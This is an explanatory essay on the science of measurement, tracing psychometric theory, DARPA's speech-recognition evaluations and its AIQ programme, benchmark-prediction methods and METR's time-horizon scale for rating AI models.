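The stronger group always does better on the same question, and every group does better on an easier question. Suppose that ability and easiness are quantities, and that success rises with their sum. The middle group does better on the hard question (40%) than the weak group does on the medium one (30%), so the gap in ability between the weak and middle groups must be bigger than the gap in difficulty between the medium and hard questions. The strong group does better on the medium question (75%) than the middle group does on the easy one (70%), so the gap in ability between the middle and strong groups must be bigger than the gap in difficulty between the easy and medium questions. Together, these imply that the strong group should do better on the hard question than the weak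 group does on the easy one, but it does worse (50% against 60%). No choice of numbers for ability and easiness can fix this, because the argument uses only which percentages are larger.

This table breaks a condition that Luce and Tukey called double cancellation. They proved that if the results satisfy it everywhere, along with some simpler conditions (for example, that every difference in difficulty has a matching difference in ability), then ability and easiness can be given numbers whose sums reproduce the order exactly. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius temperatures. Such an interval scale gives meaning to the claim that one pupil improved twice as much as another. In 1971 David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky collected this result and many like it in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*. Borsboom and Mellenbergh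 (2004) describe the theory's general pattern in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*: theorists assume that certain relations hold between objects, prove that numbers can represent those relations, and then prove how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers.

### The revolution that never happened

In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff titled an article on the theory *Abstract Measurement Theory and the Revolution That Never Happened*. Error was a large part of the theory's difficulty. The axioms specify what must follow if one result is larger than another, but a real pupil may guess, or misread a question she could have answered. With enough pupils and questions, some comparisons will violate the axioms by chance, and the original theory gave no way to decide how many violations were too many. To put right-or-wrong questions on an ordered scale, anyone who gets a hard question right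 must also get every easier one right. Even this basic requirement is so strict that Borsboom and Mellenbergh doubt whether any psychological scales satisfy it.

Cliff did not think item response theory had solved this. In 1993 he wrote, as quoted in *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?*, that the evidence for interval scales from such models was "not compelling because of the amount of error involved". Rasch's followers disagree. In *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Benjamin Wright argues that Rasch built interval scales from ordinary observations, without relying on either the physical operations Campbell demanded or Stevens's permissive definition.

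The statistician Cosma Shalizi finds it odd that psychologists neglected the theory of measurement. He writes that the theory turned a metaphysical question, whether a test captures a quantity, into a scientific one that psychologists might have been expected to answer. A funder could take this as a warning that theorists funded separately from testers may solve a problem the testers don't know they have.

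That reading is hasty, because most psychologists ignored the applied theory as well. Borsboom (2006) complains that psychometrics has barely reached mainstream psychological testing, despite a century of rapid progress in its models. A psychologist who gives everyone the same 20 questions can add up the answers. Exam programmes adopted item response theory because they couldn't score their tests that way. Testers seem to adopt a theory, whatever its origin, when it removes an obstacle in their own work, so low uptake is poor evidence that a theory is wrong or unimportant.

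### Are abilities quantities?

Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, divides measurement into two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether an attribute is a quantity, using an experiment that would come out differently if it were not. The instrumental task is to devise procedures that assign the numbers. He argues that psychometricians went straight to the instrumental task, and he thinks the scientific task was important and ignoring it was a scandal. Some attributes are not quantities (he mentions kinship and grammatical structures), so we can't assume that intelligence is one. It may have only an order, as Binet suspected.

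A ranking is enough for some purposes, such as choosing the best 500 applicants to a college. But when a study reports that one teaching method raised reading ability twice as much as another, it compares the sizes of gains, which have no meaning if the test scores only rank students.

Michell's harshest charge is that psychometricians hid their failure to test the hypothesis that mental attributes are quantitative. Scientists often accept untested hypotheses, but he calls a science pathological when it also hides the omission. He thinks psychometricians did this by adopting Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals by rule, under which nobody needs to ask whether an attribute is quantitative. Yet critics had been raising that question since at least 1920. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, repeated the charge and added that psychometricians hardly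 recognise that the hypothesis exists.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede part of this. Classical test theory, the older approach, defines a person's true score as the average over an infinite number of imaginary retests. Any test has a true score in that sense, so no data could count against the theory. They argue that item response models are different because their predictions can fail, and researchers regularly reject the models when they do. Rasch's model is also very close to what Luce and Tukey described, since its log-odds are a sum of one term for the person and one for the question. It shares this structure with *Foundations of Measurement*, but adds chance. (The two-parameter model doesn't have this structure, because there a multiplies θ.) The Rasch school replies similarly in *Scientific Measurement* that the model tests whether a single variable dominates people's answers, whereas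 simply adding up ratings assumes that one does.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh also admit that these tests never isolate Michell's question of whether ability is a quantity. A model may fit badly because ability is not a quantity, because the questions draw on two abilities, or because the curve has the wrong shape. They say that hypotheses throughout science are equally hard to isolate. Michell replies in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models, and that Borsboom and Mellenbergh had misread the philosopher of science on whom this argument relies.

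The formula gives Michell some support. When *a* is very large, the curve becomes a step, so people pass every question below their ability and fail every one above it. Their answers then show only an order. All the information about distances comes from the slips people make near their own level, and using it requires an assumption about how the frequency of slips changes with distance. Measuring ability therefore depends on an assumption about error, where measuring length depends on laying rods end to end. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that researchers can and do test such models, but Michell is right that good fit is weak evidence for a quantity.

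This history is mixed evidence for the value of use-inspired work. Testing organisations produced the theory that testers needed, but for decades they had no reason to ask whether their central assumption was true, because an exam board can operate with fair rankings alone. The pressure of use was not the only cause. Michell traces this failure to ask to a much older belief that nature is entirely quantitative. Fechner, whose work did not involve scoring exams, dismissed objections to his measurements as "mere writing in the sand".

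### From test scores to ability scales for AI

Computer scientists at universities adopted these ideas. In 2017 José Hernández-Orallo, of the Technical University of Valencia, argued in an article and a book, *The Measure of All Minds*, that AI researchers should measure abilities instead of reporting success on collections of tasks. Item response theory was an obvious tool, but its estimate of a question's difficulty depends on who answered the question. School-leavers differ little from one year to the next, but the population of AI models changes every few months. One team analysed language models' scores in 2023 and found three underlying abilities, while another team found only one in 2024.

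*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by rating the questions in advance. Its 18 rubrics cover demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 to "5 or above". The levels for knowledge run roughly from elementary school to graduate study, and in general each level is meant to be manageable for about a tenth as many people as the level before. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of 900 ratings, it agreed well with the consensus of five human raters, although all five had co-written the paper.

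A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, as in item response theory. To estimate it, the team used only questions on which no other demand had a higher level than the one being measured. On the natural science scale, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of 3,785 questions right and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its percentage below 40 but leave its ability at 4.3.

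To predict single answers, the team trained a simple statistical model on the ratings, separately for each of 15 AI models. Two figures describe how well it did. AUROC is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a question the AI model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate. Zhou and colleagues compared this with a language model that they had trained to predict success from the text of the question:

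| Questions predicted | Demand ratings: AUROC | Demand ratings: calibration error | Trained language model: AUROC | Trained language model: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.840 | 0.043 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.788 | 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.037 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks the ratings are better calibrated than the language model but no better at telling successes from failures. Their advantage appears on new material, where a measurement science should help. The averages don't show how much worse the ratings did on new benchmarks for o1, the strongest model in the study. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The team attributes o1's drop to a shortage of very hard questions, and models have become far stronger since. The new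 benchmarks were also only partly new, since every question was in text and had an answer that software could grade. Long tasks, in which a model acts over hours, would be a much harder test.

Michell's question applies even more strongly to the scales of Zhou and colleagues, who call them ratio scales, on which level 6 means twice the demand of level 3. They justify this by how they designed the levels, not by an experiment that could have shown it to be false. Good predictions don't show that the scales are ratio scales, because the predictions come from a random forest, which uses only whether a rating is above or below some threshold. It would predict equally well if the levels had no meaning beyond their order. The ability scores, however, do depend on the spacing between levels. They also depend on an assumption that success drops to zero by level 20, which matters most for models that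 still do well at level 5.

The study was not part of any testing programme, although two of its authors worked for a testing organisation, the Educational Testing Service, where Lord had developed his theory some seventy years earlier. Researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft Research and Princeton started the collaboration, according to the project's page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. The money came from a Microsoft grant programme for research on large models, from Spanish, Valencian and European public funds, and from a scholarship paid for by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, says that companies, evaluators and regulators had urgently demanded better evaluation, as quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. The researchers therefore had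 a use in mind, which puts the study in Pasteur's quadrant. But the taxonomy behind the scales came from academic work of 2017 to 2021, and no pending decision about a particular model set the timetable.

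## DARPA's programmes from speech scoring to AI guarantees

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has paid for evaluation work in two ways. From the mid-1980s it used regular tests to steer its research on speech and language, and the people involved worked out some general methods as they went. The tests produced good ways to compare systems but hardly any theory of how a system would perform outside the test. In 2024 DARPA asked mathematicians for such a theory directly, in a programme called Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ). There is little public evidence yet on whether AIQ can supply one.

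### The ARPA model

The US government founded DARPA in 1958, after Sputnik, as ARPA. Under the ARPA model, an agency funds fixed-term programmes, and each programme's manager sets its goals and milestones and can stop projects. Managers usually come from a university or a company and leave after three to five years. Patrick Shafto, who runs AIQ, is a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers University. He joined DARPA in September 2023, according to the speakers' list for *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. DARPA announced AIQ the following May.

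DARPA managers start from a technical goal that looks barely possible, whereas the National Science Foundation mostly waits for researchers to propose projects and asks their peers to rank them. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the mid-1970s, expected managers to answer a list of questions before they got any money, including who would care if the project succeeded and what its "mid-term and final exams" would be. The manager hires several teams, often with rival methods, and can stop funding any team that misses its milestones. For ideas too doubtful for a full programme, DARPA has small projects called seedlings, which are supposed to move a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

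The milestones can be very specific. In a 2026 call for a simulated marketplace in which AI agents trade, DARPA wanted a report in month 6 and a demonstration with agents from at least ten language models in month 9. By month 12, the market's "allocative efficiency", the share of possible gains from trade that the traders capture, had to exceed 90%.

A manager can run a programme this way only if there is something to measure. Other agencies have copied the model, including ARPA-E, which funds energy research, where a battery's cost and capacity are fairly easy to state. Speech research in the 1970s had no agreed measure of success.

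### Pierce's complaint about speech research

John Pierce, an engineer who directed communications research at Bell Labs, thought most work on speech recognition was a waste of money. He had already chaired a committee whose 1966 report on machine translation led the government to cut funding for the field. In 1969 he published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?", which compared speech recognition researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He wrote that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and he called the work "an experience, not an experiment" because nobody learned anything definite from it.

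Pierce's two attacks had less effect on speech funding than the linguist Mark Liberman claims. Liberman blames them for a period from 1975 to 1986 when, by his account, the US government funded neither speech recognition nor machine translation. But ARPA launched a five-year speech programme in 1971, two years after Pierce's letter, and chose not to fund a successor when it ended.

That programme's goal was to understand sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary with under 10% error, but each team chose its own task. Harpy, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University, misunderstood about 5% of sentences, while one from the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman misunderstood more than half. In Harpy's task, an average of about 33 words could come next at any point in a sentence, against nearly 200 in the other task. Harpy met the goal, but nobody could tell how much of its lead came from better recognition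 and how much from easier sentences.

### Shared data and blind scoring

Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by building the research around evaluation. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) think no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Church remembers that evaluation "was not a thing" when he was a graduate student in the late 1970s.

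Wayne's teams trained their recognisers on the same recordings. A government body, the National Bureau of Standards, then sent them new recordings without transcripts. The teams returned the transcripts their systems produced, and the Bureau scored them all the same way. The Bureau (since 1988 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST) sold no recognisers and favoured no method. Teams could no longer choose an easy task or adjust their systems after seeing the answers.

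The Bureau had started on the problem before Wayne's tests began. *Performance Assessment of Automatic Speech Recognizers* (Pallett, 1985) discussed the factors known to affect a recogniser's performance and set out test procedures for researchers, vendors and users. This work was close to the "background research" that Bush's committee had wanted a government laboratory to plan. DARPA supplied users for it, since its contractors had to take the tests.

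The main score was the word error rate:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference transcript

Suppose someone says "list the ships in the gulf" and the recogniser hears "list ships in the old golf". The scorer first lines up the two sentences:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spoken** | list | the | ships | in | the | – | gulf |
| **Recognised** | list | – | ships | in | the | old | golf |
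| **Error** | | deletion | | | | insertion | substitution |

Three errors in six spoken words give an error rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough extra words.

The result depends on how the scorer aligns the words. Comparing the sentences position by position would match only "list" and give five errors. Scoring software therefore looks for the alignment with the fewest errors, but more than one alignment may have that minimum. Here the software could also treat "old" as a mistake for "gulf" and "golf" as the extra word. The total would still be three, but this alignment would mislead an engineer who wanted to know which sounds the system confuses. In *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, Fisher and Fiscus dealt with this at NIST by preferring alignments that match similar-sounding words, which pairs "golf" with "gulf".

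NIST also settled many smaller questions of test design. In June 1988, for example, it used the same recordings to test systems trained on one person's voice and systems meant for any voice, as Pallett describes in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*. Earlier rounds had used different recordings for the two kinds of system, so a difference in scores could have come from the recordings.

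Speech researchers disliked the tests at first, and one compared them to being back in first grade. Within a few years, people who had objected to two tests a year were scoring their own systems every hour, because they could see at once whether a change had helped. Some groups took part without any DARPA money. Wayne could also show potential sponsors a chart of error rates falling year after year.

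### What the speech and translation tests taught about measurement

When two speech recognisers have error rates of 10% and 11%, the difference may be due to chance. In 1989 Larry Gillick, of the speech company Dragon Systems, and Stephen Cox, of British Telecom, worked out how to check. Errors within a sentence are not independent, since one often causes the next. They therefore cut the recordings into segments separated by stretches that both systems got right, so that an error in one segment was unlikely to affect another, and compared the two systems segment by segment.

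Suppose system A makes 300 errors across 400 segments and system B makes 260 on the same segments. A makes 0.1 more errors per segment on average. If the difference between them varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the average is 0.8 / √400 = 0.04. The gap is 2.5 standard errors, which would occur by luck only about once in 80 comparisons of equally good systems. Now suppose an analyst ignores the pairing and treats the scores as if they came from different recordings. If each system's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 per segment, the standard error is about 0.085, and the same gap is only 1.2 standard errors, which is too small to rule out luck. Pairing helps because both systems make more errors on the same mumbled passages, and subtracting one system's errors from the other's on each segment removes that shared difficulty.

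NIST built this test into its scoring software. The reasoning also applies outside speech recognition, to any two systems evaluated on the same items, including chatbots answering the same questions. But the basic idea was older. For recognisers of isolated words, whose errors can be treated as independent, Gillick and Cox recommended a simpler test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar had published in 1947 in *Psychometrika*, the main journal of mental testing.

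Translation was harder to score, because a sentence has many good translations. In 2002 researchers at IBM, partly funded by DARPA, published a score called BLEU. It calculates the fraction of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also appear in a human translation, then multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root. It also penalises output that is too short. If the human translation is "the ships left the harbour at dawn", a machine that writes "port" for "harbour" matches 6 of 7 words, 4 of 6 pairs, 2 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 runs of four, and scores 0.49. A machine that writes "dusk" for "dawn" scores 0.81, although it gets the time of departure wrong.

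IBM's researchers intended BLEU to score whole documents, preferably against several human translations. Chance errors in the scores partly average out over many sentences, but not when one system has a style that BLEU consistently scores low. In NIST's 2005 test of Arabic-to-English translation, the system that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. Researchers kept using BLEU because it was free and took seconds to run.

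These methods don't measure how well a recogniser will do with other speakers, rooms and subjects. For its 1998 test on broadcast news, NIST chose story-length segments at random from a collection of recordings. The score was therefore a fair estimate of performance on the rest of the collection, but not on a phone call from a noisy street. Engineers came to expect two to four times as many errors in the field as in an evaluation. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five companies' recognisers averaged error rates of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones, a gap that a single error rate from a standard test could not have revealed.

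The one partial theory of difficulty was perplexity, a measure that Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM proposed in 1977. It is roughly the number of equally likely words that the recogniser has to choose between at each point, and it ignores noise and accents because it depends only on the words. Perplexity would have helped with the comparison between Harpy and its rival. In DARPA's early tests, a simple grammar cut the perplexity of a 1,000-word task to about 60, and researchers reported results with and without the grammar. Perplexity is a foundational result, and developers of language models still use it. But it came from a company laboratory during the years without government funding, and it was based on Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948.

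DARPA's managers had no strong reason to pay for the missing theory. They needed to know which team was ahead and whether the field was improving, and for that a score only has to be fair to every team. When speech recognisers got good at transcribing newspapers read aloud, the sponsors moved on to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Each harder test gave the teams a new target, but nobody had to explain why the old scores had not carried over to it. Researchers with particular uses in mind looked for other measures. In *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005) turned to the methods for judging search engines.

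Shared tests with public scores later spread through machine learning. Forty years after Wayne's programme began, researchers still knew little about how and why benchmarks promote progress, according to the announcement of a workshop on benchmarks at EurIPS (2025), a conference in Copenhagen.

### A programme for the missing theory

AIQ is a direct attempt to fill this gap. In DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), Shafto complained that current evaluation gives AI systems quizzes like those we give people, even though slightly rewording a question can produce a completely different answer. He wanted "guarantees about generalization" and said that "math is required for that."

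DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (June 2024), rests on the hypothesis that mathematical methods, together with better measurement and modelling, will allow "guaranteed quantification of AI capabilities". DARPA called existing evaluation methods ad hoc and blamed their lack of theory for mistakes such as the belief that large models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack.

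The scoring can produce such a jump. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right, and its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. If that chance rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90% as models grow, the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A chart of correct sums shows the ability appearing late and quickly, although nothing changed suddenly inside the model.

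DARPA divided the problem into three levels:

| Level | What the theory has to predict | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific problems** | Results on untested questions close to the tested ones | 1 |
| **Classes of problems** | Results across a whole skill or subject, and later on combinations of them | 1 and 2 |
| **Natural classes** | Which model or design will do best on a given class | 2 |

At the level of specific problems, one tool DARPA suggested is Lipschitz continuity, which means that a function's output never changes by more than a fixed multiple, L, of the change in its input. Suppose a tester can place questions on a map where similar ones are close together, and a model succeeds 80% of the time at one point. If L is 2, its success rate at a distance of 0.05 must be between 70% and 90%. At a distance of 0.5 the limits are 0% and 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. If L is large,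 the bound is nearly useless everywhere, and Shafto's complaint about rewording implies that L may be very large for language models, at least on any map that puts a question next to its paraphrase. The mathematics of the bound is easy, but someone still has to find a map on which L is small and show that it is.

Classes of problems require a prediction about a whole region of the map. DARPA proposed describing these regions by language ability, type of problem and subject, and suggested looking for hidden skills that combine to solve a task. For natural classes, the theory should identify which model will do best at a given kind of task, such as logical reasoning, and ideally which designs suit that task before anyone has trained them. This is far more ambitious than predicting scores, and it has no precedent in mental testing, which measures people rather than designed systems.

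The programme has two kinds of team. In technical area 1, experts in mathematics, statistics or theoretical computer science derive results about generalisation and write software to demonstrate them. In technical area 2, evaluation specialists test those results at scale. An organisation could apply for both areas, but DARPA would not let it work in both, even as a subcontractor, so the theorists can't evaluate their own results.

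DARPA also supervised the theorists closely. They had to plan how to deliver software that fits the evaluators' system, attend regular meetings, talk to the government team every month and receive site visits. The programme has two 18-month phases, each ending in an evaluation. The call named the open models that the evaluators would use, Meta's Llama and one of five others, including Microsoft's phi-2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Newer models have long since surpassed all of these. This creates an unplanned test of the programme's work, because a general theory should still apply to the newer models.

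For specific problems, the evaluators hold back some test results, and the theorists' methods must predict them from the rest. The target is a prediction within 5% of the test value. If a model's held-back score is 80%, 5% of that is four percentage points, so a prediction between 76% and 84% meets the target.

Even a perfect theory could fail this if the hidden test were small. With 100 independent questions and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error of the test score is four points, the same as the allowed error, so someone who knew the true rate exactly would still miss the target about a third of the time. With 1,600 questions, the standard error falls to one point and such misses become very rare. A method could also hit the target without any theory if the hidden questions were so similar to the others that the average score on those was a good guess. A close prediction is not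 a guarantee, because a guarantee has to hold whenever its stated assumptions do, including in cases nobody has tried.

### Predicting scores from other models' answers

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, a paper that acknowledges an AIQ award, is a good example of the work so far. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), who come from three companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and from Johns Hopkins University, wrote it because evaluating every model on every benchmark costs too much. In one compilation of 133 benchmarks for leading models, only 23% of the possible scores exist. In Every Eval Ever, a public store of results, 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common.

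Evaluators often keep the answers that earlier models gave. The team uses these answers in three steps to predict a new model's score from its responses to very few questions.

First, Google software turns every question and every answer into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Second, the method compares the models two at a time. It pairs each question model A answered with each question model B answered and measures how similar the two answers are. It then averages these similarities, giving more weight to pairs of similar questions. Suppose A answered a question about a contract, and B answered one about a different contract and one about calculus. If the two contract questions have a weight of 0.9 and an answer similarity of 0.8, and the contract and calculus questions have a weight of 0.1 and an answer similarity of 0.2, then A and B have an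 affinity of (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.74. An earlier version of the method counted only questions that both models had answered, so it could not have compared A and B.

Third, the method places all the models on an eight-dimensional map, with models that give similar answers close together. It predicts a new model's score by averaging the scores of its five nearest neighbours. The mapping technique also first appeared in *Psychometrika*, in 1952. The project grew out of discussions among people who work on evaluation and was prompted by a testing problem, but its funding was for theory.

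Helm and colleagues prove two results about the method, both of which assume enough earlier models with known scores. The first is that it will almost certainly do no worse than the earlier version, however few questions the models share. This is because it can reproduce the earlier version by setting its weights to count only identical questions, and it moves away from that setting only when trials on known models show a clear gain. The second result covers models that share no questions. The earlier version then has no information about how they differ and can do no better than predict the average score. The new method beats that prediction if the cached answers reveal anything about the scores, by an amount that depends on how much they reveal.

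The team tried the method on two collections of benchmarks. HELM has 18 tasks in mathematics, medicine, law and translation, with 93 models. The other collection has 16 tasks and 45 models from Every Eval Ever. Each model answered either one or eight questions per task, and the team compared the predictions with the model's score on the full task. The "ensemble" is a weighted average of the new method's prediction and the plain score on the sampled questions. These are the average errors, where 0.1 is ten percentage points:

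| Method | HELM, 1 question | HELM, 8 questions | Every Eval Ever, 1 question | Every Eval Ever, 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sample score | 0.292 | 0.092 | 0.224 | 0.081 |
| Item response theory | 0.348 | 0.343 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| Earlier version | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.078 |
| New method | 0.137 | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Ensemble | 0.126 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.050 |

With one question per task, the plain score is nearly useless. A model whose true score is 80% gets either 0% or 100%, an average error of 32 points. The new method cuts the error on HELM by more than half. With eight questions per task, the plain score has the lower error there, 0.092 against 0.109, because chance affects it less, while the map is still wrong about some models. The ensemble has a lower error than both. Item response theory does badly on HELM because each model answered its own random selection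 of questions and, as with Anna and Ben's exams, results can't be compared without common questions.

With eight questions on HELM, both the new method and its earlier version did worse than the plain score. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026), by Helm, Johnson and Priebe, proves that the earlier version beats the plain score once there are enough earlier models, under certain technical assumptions. Together with the new theorem, this implies that the new method does too. The HELM results are consistent with both theorems, because 93 earlier models were evidently too few for eight questions. But an evaluator with 93 models can't tell from the theorems whether that is enough without running the experiment.

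The method can also predict a model's score on a benchmark it was never tested on. On HELM, with ten models and about half the scores missing, combining the method with a standard technique for filling in tables cut the error from 0.139 to 0.120. With all 93 models, the error fell only from 0.105 to 0.100, which could be due to chance. The gains on Every Eval Ever were larger, up to 28%.

Helm and colleagues made the test harder by excluding all other models from the same developer when predicting a model's score, so the prediction could not rely on near-copies. They also removed answers at random to simulate missing data, though they admit that real gaps aren't random, since whether anyone runs a benchmark depends partly on how well the model is likely to do. The proofs assume that new models are statistically similar to earlier ones, but testers care most about cases where they aren't.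 An average of five earlier models' scores cannot exceed the highest of them, so the map alone will underrate any model that outscores all its predecessors.

These figures are average errors in a test that the team designed for its own method, so they don't show whether the method meets DARPA's 5% target for AIQ. That target applies to predictions that independent evaluators check against hidden results. Even with an average error of five points, the best in the table, many individual predictions would be off by more than five points.

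### Progress by October 2026

AIQ started later than planned. DARPA had told applicants to budget for a January 2025 start, but SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) lists an award of $1,768,725 to the research institute SRI International dated 15 May 2025. If phase 1 began around then, its 18 months will end in about November 2026. As of early October 2026, no phase 1 scores appear to be public, and none would be due yet on this timetable.

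The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to test the theorists' predictions with a toolkit named MAGNET. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the toolkit. Each claim gets an "evaluation card" that records what someone has promised about an AI system and under what conditions. Kitware also plans to generate unusually hard problems from areas new to a theory. If the final evaluations include such problems, DARPA will learn where the theories' predictions stop working, which the speech tests never showed.

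On 10 July 2026 several people from the programme helped run a workshop in Seoul on combining theory with benchmarks. The workshop accepted more than 100 papers, and its four main speakers included Cozmin Ududec, who leads research on the science of evaluation at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the abstract for his talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Shafto wrote that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He promised to take stock after one year and to highlight "promising avenues". This is a modest claim from someone whose job includes defending the programme, and he gave no figures to support it.

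Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that the talk also covered using AI to translate the programme's theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This would catch faulty proofs, but not the more likely weakness of a valid proof whose assumptions don't hold for the models people use.

### Theory with a deadline

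AIQ is use-inspired basic research by Stokes's definition. DARPA wants general results about what tests can show, because the armed forces intend to rely on AI. It ranked proposals first by scientific merit and then by relevance to its mission. Applicants also had to show how they could pass their results on to research, industry or the military.

The theorists' half is also separately funded theory, because no mathematician on the programme has to decide whether a particular model is safe to use. The military sponsor matters less than one might expect, because the work is unclassified and DARPA expected not to restrict publication of fundamental research. DARPA counted both basic and applied science as "fundamental" if researchers ordinarily publish the results. It also encouraged teams to release their software under open licences.

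The deadlines matter more. Bush thought that research stops being basic when the funder expects immediate results on short-term support, and AIQ's teams have a numerical target and an evaluation after 18 months. Weber and Planck had university posts and no milestones. A theorist with 18 months will sensibly pick a problem she can already partly solve, as Helm and colleagues did when they extended a method that team members had been developing since at least 2023. AIQ may well speed up theory that is nearly ready, but it is poorly suited to finding out that the whole approach to measuring ability is wrong, which might take ten years and produce no predictions in the meantime.

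AIQ still has an advantage over the speech programme for anyone who wants measurement science. Wayne's teams competed to build better speech recognisers, and measurement methods were a by-product that interested only a few of them. AIQ's teams compete on how well they predict test results, so a team that ignores what a score means outside the test will do badly, provided the evaluators' hidden questions differ enough from those the theorists have seen.

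## METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tests whether the most capable AI models can act on their own in dangerous ways. In March 2025 its staff introduced the time horizon, a scale that rates a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. The scale is a recent example of embedded measurement research because the people who designed it test models for a living. It gave forecasters a trend they could extend, but by mid-2026 METR could no longer place the newest models on it with any confidence.

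### Why METR wanted a new scale

Donations pay for METR's work. METR says its first large source of money was the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It also thanks the Sijbrandij Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR said it would use the money to "develop and deploy" methods for assessing AI agents, so the grant covered research on methods as well as testing. METR does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does accept free access to the companies' models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has listed this access among METR's conflicting incentives.

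Many of those companies have promised to add safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities, so they and governments want to know when that will happen. Ordinary benchmarks are little help because models soon pass nearly all of the questions, and nobody can compare scores on one benchmark with scores on its replacement. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a single scale for models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of 2025. They took the idea of measuring tasks by how long they take people from earlier writing on AI forecasts, including a 2023 essay by Richard Ngo.

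### From timed tasks to a curve

The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

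Skilled contractors with about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the longer tasks, and METR's own staff timed the very short ones. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the team fitted a curve for each model:

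P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time t. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response theory formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the model rather than the question. METR also bases difficulty on how long people take, so a model's horizon does not change when other models are added to the data.

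The formula is simpler when written as odds, because the odds of success are (h/t)^β. Suppose a model produces these results:

| Human time | 4 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Success rate** | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| **Odds of success** | 15 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 16 |

The curve crosses 50% at one hour, and β is 1 because making a task four times longer divides the odds of success by four. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β were 0.5, a task would have to be 16 times shorter to reach those odds, and the 80% horizon would be just under four minutes. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

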